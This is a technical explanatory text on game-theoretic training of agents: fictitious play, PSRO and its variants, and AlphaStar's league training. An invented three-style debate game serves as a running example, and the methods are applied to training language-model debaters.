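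The second condition allows more weight on recent opponents. Brown's procedure uses αₙ = 1/*n*, which weights all rounds equally. With αₙ = 1/√*n*, the hundredth response gets 10% of the weight instead of 1%, and poor early policies lose influence sooner. A constant weight violates the condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) reports that when constant weights were used in an exact version of fictitious play for poker, exploitability seemed to level off rather than go to zero.

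The first condition is harder to meet in practice, because a fixed training budget per round might leave a fixed shortfall. But the average changes little between late rounds, so the last best response is a good starting point for the next one. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) shows that if a response is within ε of the best and the average then shifts by a weight α, the response is within ε + α(*R* − ε) of the best against the new average, where *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. In the three-style game *R* is 60 points. A response that is 2 points short when α is 1/20 starts the next round at most 4.9 points short, and when α is 1/100, at most 2.6. Each round therefore has a smaller shortfall to make up, although whether a fixed budget per round guarantees convergence is still open. In Heinrich and Silver's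 tests, adding random errors to the best responses made the results worse, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level.

### Fictitious self-play with samples

Averaging strategies is less straightforward in games with many decisions, such as poker and debate. Suppose one checkpoint opens with a citation and defends it when challenged, while another opens with twenty claims and adds more when challenged. An equal average of the two means flipping a coin before the debate and letting the chosen checkpoint argue throughout. Flipping a new coin at every turn would instead produce a debater that might open with a citation and then answer a challenge with new claims, which neither checkpoint would do.

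A single policy can reproduce the coin flip at the start, but it has to weight each checkpoint's next move by how likely that checkpoint was to have reached the current situation. After a citation, only the first checkpoint gets any weight. Heinrich and colleagues compared averaging with and without these weights in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Over 400,000 iterations, averaging without them gave noisy results, while the weighted average reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

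Calculating the weights for every situation is impossible in a large game. Heinrich and colleagues introduced fictitious self-play, which replaces both halves of Brown's procedure with learning from samples. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponent's average strategy. It then learns the player's own average strategy by sampling whole games from past responses and training a model with supervised learning to predict what the player did. This sampling weights the checkpoints without any explicit calculation, because a checkpoint that rarely reaches a situation contributes few examples of it.

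In a simplified last betting round of Texas hold'em, with a starting pot of 6 and realistic beliefs about the opponent's cards, this method reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. These figures are sums of the two players' gains, so the averages over the two roles are 0.055 and more than 0.13. The exact version did better in six-card Leduc, which suggests that sampling helps when the game is too large to traverse in full.

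### One network for the best response, one for the average

Neural fictitious self-play, from the 2016 paper, turns the two halves into two networks per player that train at the same time. Each player does the following:

1. Before a game, choose the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise, and use it for the whole game.
2. Save what happened in a first memory, which holds recent play. The best-response network learns from it by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible move.
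3. If the best-response network was playing, save its moves in a second memory as well.
4. Train the average network to imitate the second memory.

The 10% in step 1 is a compromise. If all players always used the average network, they would train against the right opponents, but none would produce best-response play for the average network to copy. At 50%, progress stalled.

The second memory has limited space but must represent the whole history. Heinrich and Silver therefore used reservoir sampling, which replaces entries at random so that every past move is equally likely to remain. When they kept only the most recent moves, training diverged. A debater's average would face the same problem if it were distilled only from recent checkpoints.

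In Leduc hold'em, the average network reached an exploitability of 0.06, a level the exact method typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach. Ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play remained highly exploitable. Heinrich and Silver also trained a network to imitate that learner's average behaviour over time, but it didn't approach equilibrium either. They attribute this to the training data, since a learner that plays only its current strategy sees a narrow and quickly changing set of situations.

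The result in full-size limit Texas hold'em is weaker evidence because it comes from matches against three opponents and doesn't measure exploitability. The agent lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand. That is respectable for a program without built-in poker knowledge, since folding every hand loses 750 thousandths. The theorem about averages also doesn't guarantee that the neural version beats simpler methods on a fixed budget, and in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison it usually didn't.

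### What to average when the player is a language model

Brown's procedure counts how often the opponent made each move. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which studies negotiation between language models, points out that exact statements hardly ever recur, so such counts are useless, and that nobody can search all possible texts for the best reply. Debate training can avoid the first problem by treating each checkpoint as one move. Because of the second, training runs can only approximate a best response, which Leslie and Collins allow if the approximation is close enough.

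To train against the average, the developer saves a checkpoint after each round. For each training debate in the next round, the developer picks one saved opponent uniformly at random and uses it until the verdict. In proposer–critic debate, the proposer trains against past critics and the critic against past proposers.

Averaging the checkpoints' weights does not generally produce their average strategy. Even in the simplest case, where two checkpoints differ only in their final layer, it produces the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose one checkpoint opens with Evidence, Overload and Rebuttal in 90%, 1% and 9% of debates, and the other in 1%, 90% and 9%. Their average strategy is 45.5%, 45.5% and 9%, but the network with averaged weights plays about 34%, 34% and 32%, opening with Rebuttal more than three times as often as either checkpoint. When the checkpoints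 differ in deeper layers, the result is harder to predict.

The developer can instead keep the pool and draw a checkpoint for each whole debate. This reproduces the average opponent exactly but requires storing every checkpoint. Alternatively, the developer can distil the pool into one model, as in fictitious self-play. Each checkpoint generates the same number of whole debates, and the model learns to imitate the statements in them. A language model suits this well because it can infer from the transcript so far which checkpoint it should be continuing. The distilled model won't be a perfect copy, and an attacker could exploit its errors. Some debater and verifier training follows this approach more loosely, by reusing data from earlier rounds.

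*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) uses a kind of distillation that takes less compute and changes no weights. Its policies are written instructions, and a language model summarises an opponent's past instructions into one text that represents their uniform mixture. Another model then writes a best response to that text. The summary keeps what the past policies have in common, but the mixture also includes their differences. For example, a debater told to combine Evidence, Overload and Rebuttal in every debate has a fourth style, and the best response to it may lose to the three separate styles.

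### The last checkpoint has no guarantee

Robinson's theorem applies to the average policy, but developers usually deploy the final checkpoint. In the three-style example, the average after 10,000 rounds is exploitable by 0.12 points. The policy played in round 10,000 is pure Evidence, which is exploitable by 10 points, as in round 1. Whenever Overload is the best response, even late in training, that round's policy is exploitable by 30 points.

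Leslie and Collins describe one kind of learner for which the difference disappears. It moves a shrinking fraction of its probability toward the policy that currently looks best, rather than jumping to it, so its current strategy is itself the average, and that strategy converges. This works for probabilities in a table, where a small step toward a best response is a true mixture of the old strategy and the best response. A small step in a network's weights doesn't produce such a mixture, for the reason given above.

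A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the pool or its distilled copy. With equal weights, this is unattractive if training has run for only a few rounds. After 20 rounds, for example, the starting model would still argue one debate in twenty, however badly it argues. Giving recent checkpoints more weight helps, and so does training more often against opponents that still win, which is how AlphaStar's league works. But neither rule measures how much each checkpoint contributes to a hard-to-beat mixture. To measure that, the developer needs to know how the checkpoints fare against one another.

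## Policy-space response oracles: growing a population from a payoff table

A *payoff table* holds the estimated win rate of every saved policy against every other. Solving it as a small game gives a mixture of policies that no policy in the table can beat. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) alternates between solving such a table and training a new policy against the solution. An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a best response.

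### The double oracle method

PSRO extends the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003. According to a survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, the three were working on robust planning, which they treated as a zero-sum game with a vast number of strategies. The method starts with a few policies per player and finds an equilibrium of the *restricted game*, in which both players may use only those policies. Each player then searches the full game for a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the pool. These steps repeat until neither player can find a response that improves its payoff. The current mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game, because the search also covered policies outside the pool.

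In a game with finitely many policies, this has to end. No policy already in the pool can gain against the restricted equilibrium, so every round that finds a gain also finds a new policy. With the three debating styles, a debater who starts with Evidence goes through these pools:

| Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | always Evidence | Overload | 10 points |
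| Evidence, Overload | always Overload | Rebuttal | 30 points |
| all three | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | none gains | 0 |

The double oracle method needs only two best responses to reach the equilibrium, whereas fictitious play needed about 160 rounds to get below one point. Fictitious play takes longer because it can change a style's weight only by training that style again, while the double oracle method trains each style once and calculates the weights.

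But the middle row is worse than the first. When the pool contains only Evidence and Overload, Overload gets all the weight because it beats Evidence, and neither exposes Overload's weakness to Rebuttal.

### From exact responses to trained ones

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact search for a best response with reinforcement learning and the exact payoffs with estimates from simulated games. For a symmetric debate, the procedure is as follows:

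1. Start with one policy, such as the model before debate training.
2. Run many debates between every pair of policies in the pool and record the win rates in the payoff table.
3. Solve the table for a mixture.
4. Freeze the mixture and train a new policy against it by reinforcement learning, drawing one opponent from the mixture for each debate.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, fill in its row and column of the table, and return to step 3.
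6. Stop when the new policy no longer wins more than half its debates against the mixture, or when the budget runs out.

The result is the final mixture, and the developer draws a policy from it for each debate. Proposers and critics need separate pools, so the rows of the table are proposers, the columns are critics, and every round trains one of each.

Step 3 is a linear program. If *A*ᵢⱼ is policy *i*'s score against policy *j*, the equilibrium weights *x* solve

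$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i = 1,\qquad x_i \ge 0$$

The mixture's weights maximise the score *v* that it is guaranteed against every policy in the pool. Estimation error does limited harm, because in a symmetric game where no entry in the payoff table is off by more than two points, the solved mixture loses by at most two points to any policy in the pool. This bound doesn't cover policies outside the pool, which are the bigger danger.

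PSRO also allows other mixtures in step 3, and Lanctot and colleagues showed that this choice alone reproduces several older regimes:

| Opponents during training | Resulting regime |
|---|---|
| only the policy now in training | self-play |
| only the latest finished policy | iterated best response, which runs in a circle on the three styles |
| all finished policies, equally often | fictitious play |
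| the equilibrium of the payoff table | double oracle |

The equilibrium has a drawback as a training opponent. Policies with zero weight never appear, so the new policy may do badly against them and in any situation that only they bring about. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed solvers that keep every policy in play. One of them, projected replicator dynamics, adjusts the weights *x* of one player's policies and *y* of the other's in small steps along

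$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\right]$$

A policy gains weight when it scores above its side's average. After each step, the solver moves the weights to the nearest mixture that gives every policy at least a minimum probability.

### Exploitability that rises before it falls

The jump from 10 to 30 points matters because a developer who can train only a few best responses may have to stop partway through. Such rises can also occur in games other than this invented one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with nine policies in which the double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

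Their remedy changes how the mixture is chosen. The player still has to use policies from the pool, but the opponent may use any policy in the full game:

$$\min_{\sigma \,\in\, \text{mixtures over the pool}}\;\; \max_{\pi \,\in\, \text{all policies}} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here *u* is the opponent's score. The solution is the pool's least exploitable mixture. Adding a policy can't increase the minimum exploitability, because the old mixture is still available. For the pool of Evidence and Overload, the solution is to use each half the time, which is exploitable by 5 points rather than 30. The debater's exploitability then goes from 10 to 5 to 0.

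In the example, Overload and Rebuttal both score 5 points above even against the half-and-half mixture. If training finds Overload, which is already in the pool, the pool doesn't grow and exploitability stays at 5 points. The exact method therefore has to pick a best response that is not yet in the pool, and McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may have trouble finding one.

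The exact calculation also requires all the policies in the full game, so the practical version, Anytime PSRO, approximates it. It starts with equal weights on the policies in the pool and trains an attacker against the mixture for a few steps. It then shifts some weight toward the pool policies that do best against that attacker. It repeats the training and reweighting until the end of the round, when the attacker joins the pool. Since the attacker is never a full best response, the guarantee no longer holds.

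Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bidding. In Leduc hold'em with neural networks, the two did about equally well, but Anytime PSRO's exploitability fluctuated less. The difference was clearest in a small game with continuous moves, where PSRO took roughly five million episodes to become as hard to exploit as its random starting policy. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout that game's training, and its exploitability rarely rose.

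### Pools that have to grow very large

If each round adds a single unmixed policy, the pool must contain every policy in an equilibrium's mix to reach that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the double oracle method has to list all three moves. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Zhang and Sandholm that, under certain tie-breaking rules, the method takes exponentially many rounds in some games with several moves and hidden information.

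PSRO may have to add every policy in a game before it reaches an equilibrium, even if the game has a simple one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied rules that calculate the mixture from the pool's own payoff table, including the equilibrium, equal weights and projected replicator dynamics. For any such rule, any starting policy and any number *N*, there is a symmetric game with *N* policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or first adds all *N*. This holds even when some equilibrium of the game uses only *S* policies (*S* is odd) and a different choice of mixtures would have reached equilibrium within *S* + 2 rounds. This happens because the rule uses no information about policies outside the pool, so a game can be arranged in which the best response to its mixture is always another useless policy.

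The case *S* = 1 is relevant to debate, where the hope is that one honest way of arguing beats all others. In the worst case, PSRO would still train every other style before finding it. The faster choice of mixtures requires payoffs from the full game, which nobody has in practice. However, these games were constructed to be worst cases, and Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that in many games, equilibria use a smaller share of the available policies as the games get longer.

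Two methods try to improve the pool more with each policy they add. Their logic is easiest to see when the pool contains only Evidence and we ask which policy would help most. The table gives the least exploitable mixture after each possible addition.

| Added to Evidence | Its win rate against Evidence | Its weight in the best mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 60% | 1/2 | 5 points |
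| Rebuttal | 30% | 1/6 | 3.3 points |
| equal mixture of all three styles | 46.7% | 1/2 | 1.7 points |
| equilibrium mixture | 50% | all | 0 |

Overload is the best response to Evidence but the least useful of the four. Although Rebuttal loses to Evidence, it protects the pool against Overload. A rough mixture of all the styles helps more than any single style.

#### Adding a mixed policy

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the advantage of mixtures. Each round adds the usual best response, which trains against the pool, and a second policy, which trains at the same time against that best response. As in fictitious play, the method keeps the second policy's average over the round rather than its final version.

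McAleer and colleagues illustrate the need for mixed policies with six-move rock-paper-scissors, in which each move beats one neighbour, loses to the other and draws with the rest. They state that a method that adds only pure best responses must list all six moves. Strictly, that claim holds only for an odd number of moves, because with six, an equal mixture of every second move is also an equilibrium.

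Self-play PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice, small versions of Battleship and Goofspiel, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times, especially in the first few rounds. Later, Self-play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, because the weights are harder to learn while one of the policies keeps changing. McAleer and colleagues therefore switched to Anytime PSRO partway through, but they had no principled way to time the switch. The second policy isn't guaranteed to come close to equilibrium.

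#### Choosing additions by their effect on the pool

Global PSRO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, picks the addition that most improves the pool as a whole. It measures a pool by its *population exploitability*, the exploitability of the best mixture over its policies, as in the last column above. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect several mixtures over the pool, one from an ordinary solver and the others at random.
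2. Train a response to each. A single network that takes the mixture as an input learns all of them together.
3. For each response, estimate the population exploitability that the pool would have after adding it, using an attacker as in Anytime PSRO.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker trained against its pool.

Even this search is limited to best responses. With only Evidence in the pool, there is only one possible mixture, so Overload is the only candidate in step 2 and the method can't find the more useful Rebuttal. The attacker in step 4 could still be Rebuttal.

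Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker (a three-card game), Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. It reached the lowest population exploitability in every game except Kuhn poker, where ordinary PSRO was slightly better. The table shows part of their results for 13-card Goofspiel. Each method had the same budget, and the figures use the game's own payoff scale and are averaged over four runs.

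| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium of the table | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| PSRO with a diversity bonus, equilibrium | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL (one network for the whole pool), equilibrium | 0.337 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

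Projected replicator dynamics, which was meant to prevent overfitting, did worst in the end. Global PSRO's lead comes mostly from the selection step, since picking a candidate at random removed much of the benefit in the smaller games. These figures depend on trained attackers, because finding exact values takes too much computation for a game this size. Global PSRO was compared only with other PSRO methods, so the result doesn't show whether it would beat the well-tuned self-play that outperformed basic PSRO in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison.

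#### Limiting the pool

In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and cap the pool's size. They note that filling the payoff table can take longer than training the policies. Anytime PSRO and self-play PSRO avoid the table by taking their weights from the results of training games. But as the pool grows, a fixed number of training games has to cover more opponents, so the weights become less accurate and the new policy gets less practice against each opponent.

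Liu and colleagues therefore keep a fixed-size window of policies and remove one whenever a new policy would exceed it. They build a rough payoff table from the training results, which are imprecise because the learner was improving as it played. The policy with the lowest average payoff may be the only one that beats a strong opponent, so they sort the policies into layers and drop the weakest policy from the lowest layer. They report much lower exploitability than earlier methods that don't use a payoff table.

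But a window that is too small rules out equilibrium. If the debater could keep only two of the three styles, the best pair, Evidence and Rebuttal, would still be exploitable by 3.3 points. A developer doesn't know in advance how many policies the equilibrium needs.

### Best responses that are weak, alike or slow to train

PSRO can tolerate imperfect best responses. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, it still converges in finite games as long as each search has some chance of finding a better response. The practical difficulty is knowing when to stop. Suppose the pool contains Evidence and Overload, and training against pure Overload produces only another version of Overload. The new policy wins 50% of its debates, so PSRO stops and estimates exploitability at zero, when it is actually 30 points. Bighashdel and colleagues call this kind of result a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*,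 which means only that the search found no better response with the resources available.

Near-copies also waste rounds without ending the process. A second Overload debater with different wording adds a row to the table but hardly any new mixtures. Many variants add a bonus for being different to the training objective:

$$\beta = \arg\max_{\beta}\; u(\beta,\sigma) + \lambda\,\text{diversity}(\beta)$$

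*Response diversity* rewards policies whose results against the pool differ from those of existing policies. Liu and colleagues object that new results don't necessarily bring the pool closer to equilibrium. *Behavioural diversity* rewards policies for choosing different moves, measured for example by the KL divergence between policies. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel test, a behavioural bonus made results worse with all four mixture solvers at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, it improved the average result with three of the solvers but not with the equilibrium solver. A debater could earn a behavioural bonus just by rephrasing the same arguments.

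Standard PSRO also trains its policies one after another, since each new opponent mixture depends on the previous policy. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version with a fixed number of levels, which all train at the same time against slightly outdated copies of the levels below. Pipeline PSRO (2020) refined this hierarchy and, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, reached state-of-the-art results in Barrage Stratego, a smaller form of Stratego. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines a similar pipeline with weights learned during training, and starts each new response from the previous one instead of from scratch. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, the paper reports a 50-fold reduction in running time and a tenfold reduction in data at about the same exploitability. Neither game is large, and parallel training reduces running time but not the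 number of best responses.

Another way to save data is to train both players' best responses on the same games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) has the current mixtures play each other once and trains every player's response on the recorded games. But the recordings contain only what the current policies do. If the mixture is pure Overload, no transcript shows a line-by-line rebuttal, so a debater can't learn from the data that rebuttals would win.

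The paper tests three remedies. The first, a conservative version, departs from the current mixture only where there is enough data. The second adds targeted exploratory moves while recording games. The third alternates between shared recordings and ordinary best-response training. In Leduc hold'em, targeted exploration gave the best trade-off between data and accuracy, and the alternating version came close to standard PSRO with far fewer training games. The conservative version seems least suited to finding a new debating style, since it stays with the old ones wherever data is missing.

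### Best responses written as programs

A language model can also search for a best response. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new policy as a program. The prompt contains the game's rules, the programming interface, and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary of how they play. The rest of the loop is PSRO, and each of the 20 rounds has a payoff table and an equilibrium mixture.

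Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of using the model. It wrote a program in one attempt, revised a losing program up to ten times after seeing its score, or served as part of AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many programs in parallel. They tested the final mixtures on two games. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match, the opponents were 43 programs from past competitions. In Leduc hold'em, with 100 hands per match, the opponents were a near-equilibrium player, a bot that always calls and a bot that always folds. The table gives the average result and the largest average loss to any one opponent. For the single attempt and the revisions, the results are from runs with written summaries as input.

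| How PSRO found its responses | Rock-paper-scissors: average / largest loss | Leduc: average / largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 / 25.2 | 49.3 / 4.4 |
| up to ten revisions | 99.3 / 31.6 | 43.8 / 9.8 |
| one attempt | 130.2 / 66.7 | 40.4 / 19.6 |
| deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 / 423.2 | 13.3 / 58.4 |

In both games, a stronger search reduced the worst loss. In rock-paper-scissors it also lowered the average, because the equilibrium gives weak opponents little weight and the search gains little by exploiting them. Without information about the opponents, single attempts had a similar average in rock-paper-scissors, 135.3, but a worst loss of 614.2.

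Including the five policies with the most weight in the model's prompt generally worked better than including only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest this is because the equilibrium often put most of its weight on the newest policy, as it does in the pool of Evidence and Overload. The minimum then left a single opponent in the prompt, and the model wrote a program that was brittle against the others.

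The worst losses understate exploitability because they come from a fixed list of opponents rather than an attacker trained to beat the mixture. The averages are over five runs in rock-paper-scissors and three in Leduc. The spread across runs for AlphaEvolve's worst loss in rock-paper-scissors was 20.3, nearly as large as the loss. Gemini's training data probably also included discussion of strategies for both games, although it still had to respond to the particular programs in the pool.

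One advantage of the programs is that people can read them. One of the best poker programs estimates how often its opponent folds and adjusts its own bluffing accordingly. Debate has no such compact programs, but written instructions could serve the same purpose. Hennes and colleagues describe earlier work by Gemp and colleagues (2024) that combined language models with game solvers, including PSRO, to write strategic instructions for negotiations and debates.

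## League training: main agents and exploiters

PSRO trains each best response against a mixture computed by solving a payoff table. League training instead trains several agents at once and chooses their opponents by simple rules based on win rates. Some of the agents, called *exploiters*, train only to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see most of their opponent's army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

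DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that fictitious self-play alone had not produced strong agents. The team's solution resembles the way a human player improves by practising with a friend who tries to expose the player's flaws rather than become good against everyone.

### Three kinds of agent

Every agent starts as a model that imitates human play. As it trains, it saves checkpoints to a shared pool called the league, where they stay permanently. The types of agent differ in which opponents they train against, when they save a checkpoint, and whether they then reset to the starting model.

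| Agent | Trains against | Saves a checkpoint | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents (self-play); 50% all checkpoints; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, or their old checkpoints while it rarely wins | after beating all current main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every checkpoint |
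| League exploiter | all checkpoints | after beating every checkpoint in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | with 25% probability after each checkpoint |

If no opponents qualify for the 15% of games, the main agent plays those games against itself. StarCraft II has three playable races, and AlphaStar's league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. These 12 agents produced almost 900 checkpoints in 44 days.

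In debate, the main agent would be the debater the developer wants to deploy. Suppose it plays Evidence. A main exploiter may then discover Overload, which wins only 60% of debates, so the exploiter trains until the time limit, saves a checkpoint and starts over. The main agent now faces Overload regularly and has to learn to counter it. If it just switches to Overload, a main exploiter can find Rebuttal, which wins 80% and enters the league early. Once all three styles are in the league, a league exploiter can reach its 70% target only with a new style. The resets encourage variety because a restarted exploiter may find a different weakness.

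### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious play draws all checkpoints equally often, which wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar uses *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP). If the learner's win rate against checkpoint *i* is *x*ᵢ, PFSP draws that checkpoint with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p \;\text{ or }\; f(x) = x(1-x)$$

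The first weighting favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as *p* grows. The second favours opponents near the learner's own level. For a learner that plays Evidence against one frozen copy of each style, the shares are:

| Frozen opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal shares | (1−*x*)² | *x*(1−*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| Overload | 40% | 33% | 51% | 34% |
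| Rebuttal | 70% | 33% | 13% | 30% |

When opponents are drawn in equal shares, Evidence is already tied with Rebuttal as the best response, so the learner has no reason to change. When the shares follow (1−*x*)², Evidence scores 2.6 points below even and Rebuttal scores 8.3 points above, which pushes the learner toward an answer to Overload.

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of games against each of 899 checkpoints but only 30% against one new exploiter. If games were split equally among opponents, the exploiter would get about 0.1% of them, so losing to it would barely lower the main agent's average win rate. Weighting opponents by (1−*x*)² gives the exploiter 18% of the games.

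The same weighting is wasteful for a weak learner. Suppose a freshly reset exploiter wins 2% of games against the current main agent and 40% against an old checkpoint. It would play 73% of its games against the current main agent under (1−*x*)², losing nearly all of them, but only 8% under *x*(1−*x*). Main exploiters therefore use *x*(1−*x*) when they play old checkpoints, and main agents use it when they are struggling.

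Vinyals and colleagues describe (1−*x*)ᵖ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst win rate instead of the average. The approximation can be rough, because with a fixed pool, a learner that keeps improving against these shares is minimising the sum of (1−*x*ᵢ)ᵖ⁺¹ over all opponents, and the worst opponent dominates that sum only when *p* is large. If the pool holds one copy of each debating style and the learner can mix them, *p* = 2 leads to a mix of 68% Evidence and 32% Rebuttal, which is exploitable by 6.3 points. With *p* = 20, the mix is 53% Evidence, 29% Overload and 18% Rebuttal, which is exploitable by 0.8 points. Unlike PSRO's solver, PFSP isn't designed to find the pool's exact equilibrium.

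### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately on one map, with one race and 10 billion training steps per run. They measured playing strength in Elo points against a fixed set of test opponents. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training. The first comparison used main agents only.

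| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against its past |
|---|---|---|
| current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| all past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| past versions by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat past opponents, while fictitious self-play avoided this forgetting but learned slowly. Combining self-play with PFSP avoided both problems. The combination beat plain self-play by only 21 Elo points, or at most about three extra wins in 100 games, so the main reason to mix in past opponents is to reduce forgetting.

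Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Part of this gain may come from familiarity, because the test opponents included early exploiters from the full AlphaStar league.

Elo also says little about exploitability in a non-transitive game, so the study also reports *relative population performance* (RPP), a measure that Balduzzi and colleagues introduced for comparing whole populations. It takes the table $P_{AB}$ of win rates between the policies of league *A* and those of league *B*, finds the equilibrium mixtures $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the game in which each side picks from its own league, and calculates *A*'s expected win rate:

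$$\mathrm{RPP}(A,B) = p_A^{\top} P_{AB}\, p_B$$

Suppose one league contains Evidence and Overload, and the other contains Evidence and Rebuttal. Averaged over all four pairings, each league wins 50%. At equilibrium, the first league plays Evidence 2/3 of the time and Overload 1/3, while the second plays Evidence 5/6 of the time and Rebuttal 1/6. The first league then wins 53.3%. Adding a weak policy to a league can't lower its RPP, because the league can leave that policy out of its mixture.

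RPP was 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. RPP is better evidence of robustness than Elo, but it covers only the weaknesses that agents in the opposing league have learned to attack. A trained exploiter could find others, so exploiters are also useful for measuring exploitability.

The full league contained many cycles, but few involved only main agents. For one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each win rate was at least 70%, and found about 3 million with at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium mixture of the whole league consisted mostly of recent checkpoints.

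### When a large population is needed

A league takes a lot of compute to run, so it matters whether a game has enough cycles to justify one. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in many games people play for enjoyment form a similar shape. Height represents a strategy's overall strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, but many ways to be mediocre.

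To measure the width, they solve a game's payoff table, put the policies with positive weight in the solution into a first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. They prove that if a population contains an entire cluster, any new policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. Suppose a fourth debating style beats Evidence, Overload and Rebuttal. If the population contains only Evidence, Overload beats it without being a real improvement, and training may cycle. If the population contains all three, only the fourth style beats every member.

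The population therefore needs to be large where the shape is wide, but it can be small if the learner starts near the narrow top. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 tree-search players for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A simple training loop replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest policy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size almost always reached the strongest policies.

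Records of human games partly support the account. *JiangJun* (2023) analyses over 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) and finds the strongest non-transitivity among players with middling ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that the population size needed for convergence doesn't always match the size of the largest cluster. AlphaStar's league has the expected shape too, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that it reflects how the league trained and may not describe StarCraft itself. The league's early agents look as if they lose on purpose because all later agents trained to beat them.

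Training won't necessarily run into the long cycles that exist in a game. The same paper proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but the strategies in the proof use their early moves to signal their identity and then win or lose on purpose, depending on the opponent. A strong starting model is unlikely to play like that.

In some games, strategies do not become less varied as play improves. In Blotto, for example, where players distribute units over several fields, the clusters keep growing. Nobody knows which pattern debate follows. A small population may be enough if the strongest debaters all argue in much the same way, but the equilibrium of the invented game requires all three styles.

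### Starting from human play

AlphaStar's agents started reinforcement learning high on the spinning top's skill axis because they had first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games between human players. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged them from departing from the imitation model. Main agents sometimes received extra reward for following an opening and army composition sampled from a human game. New strategies are hard to discover without such help. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will usually lose when it first tries air units, so training discourages it from trying them again.

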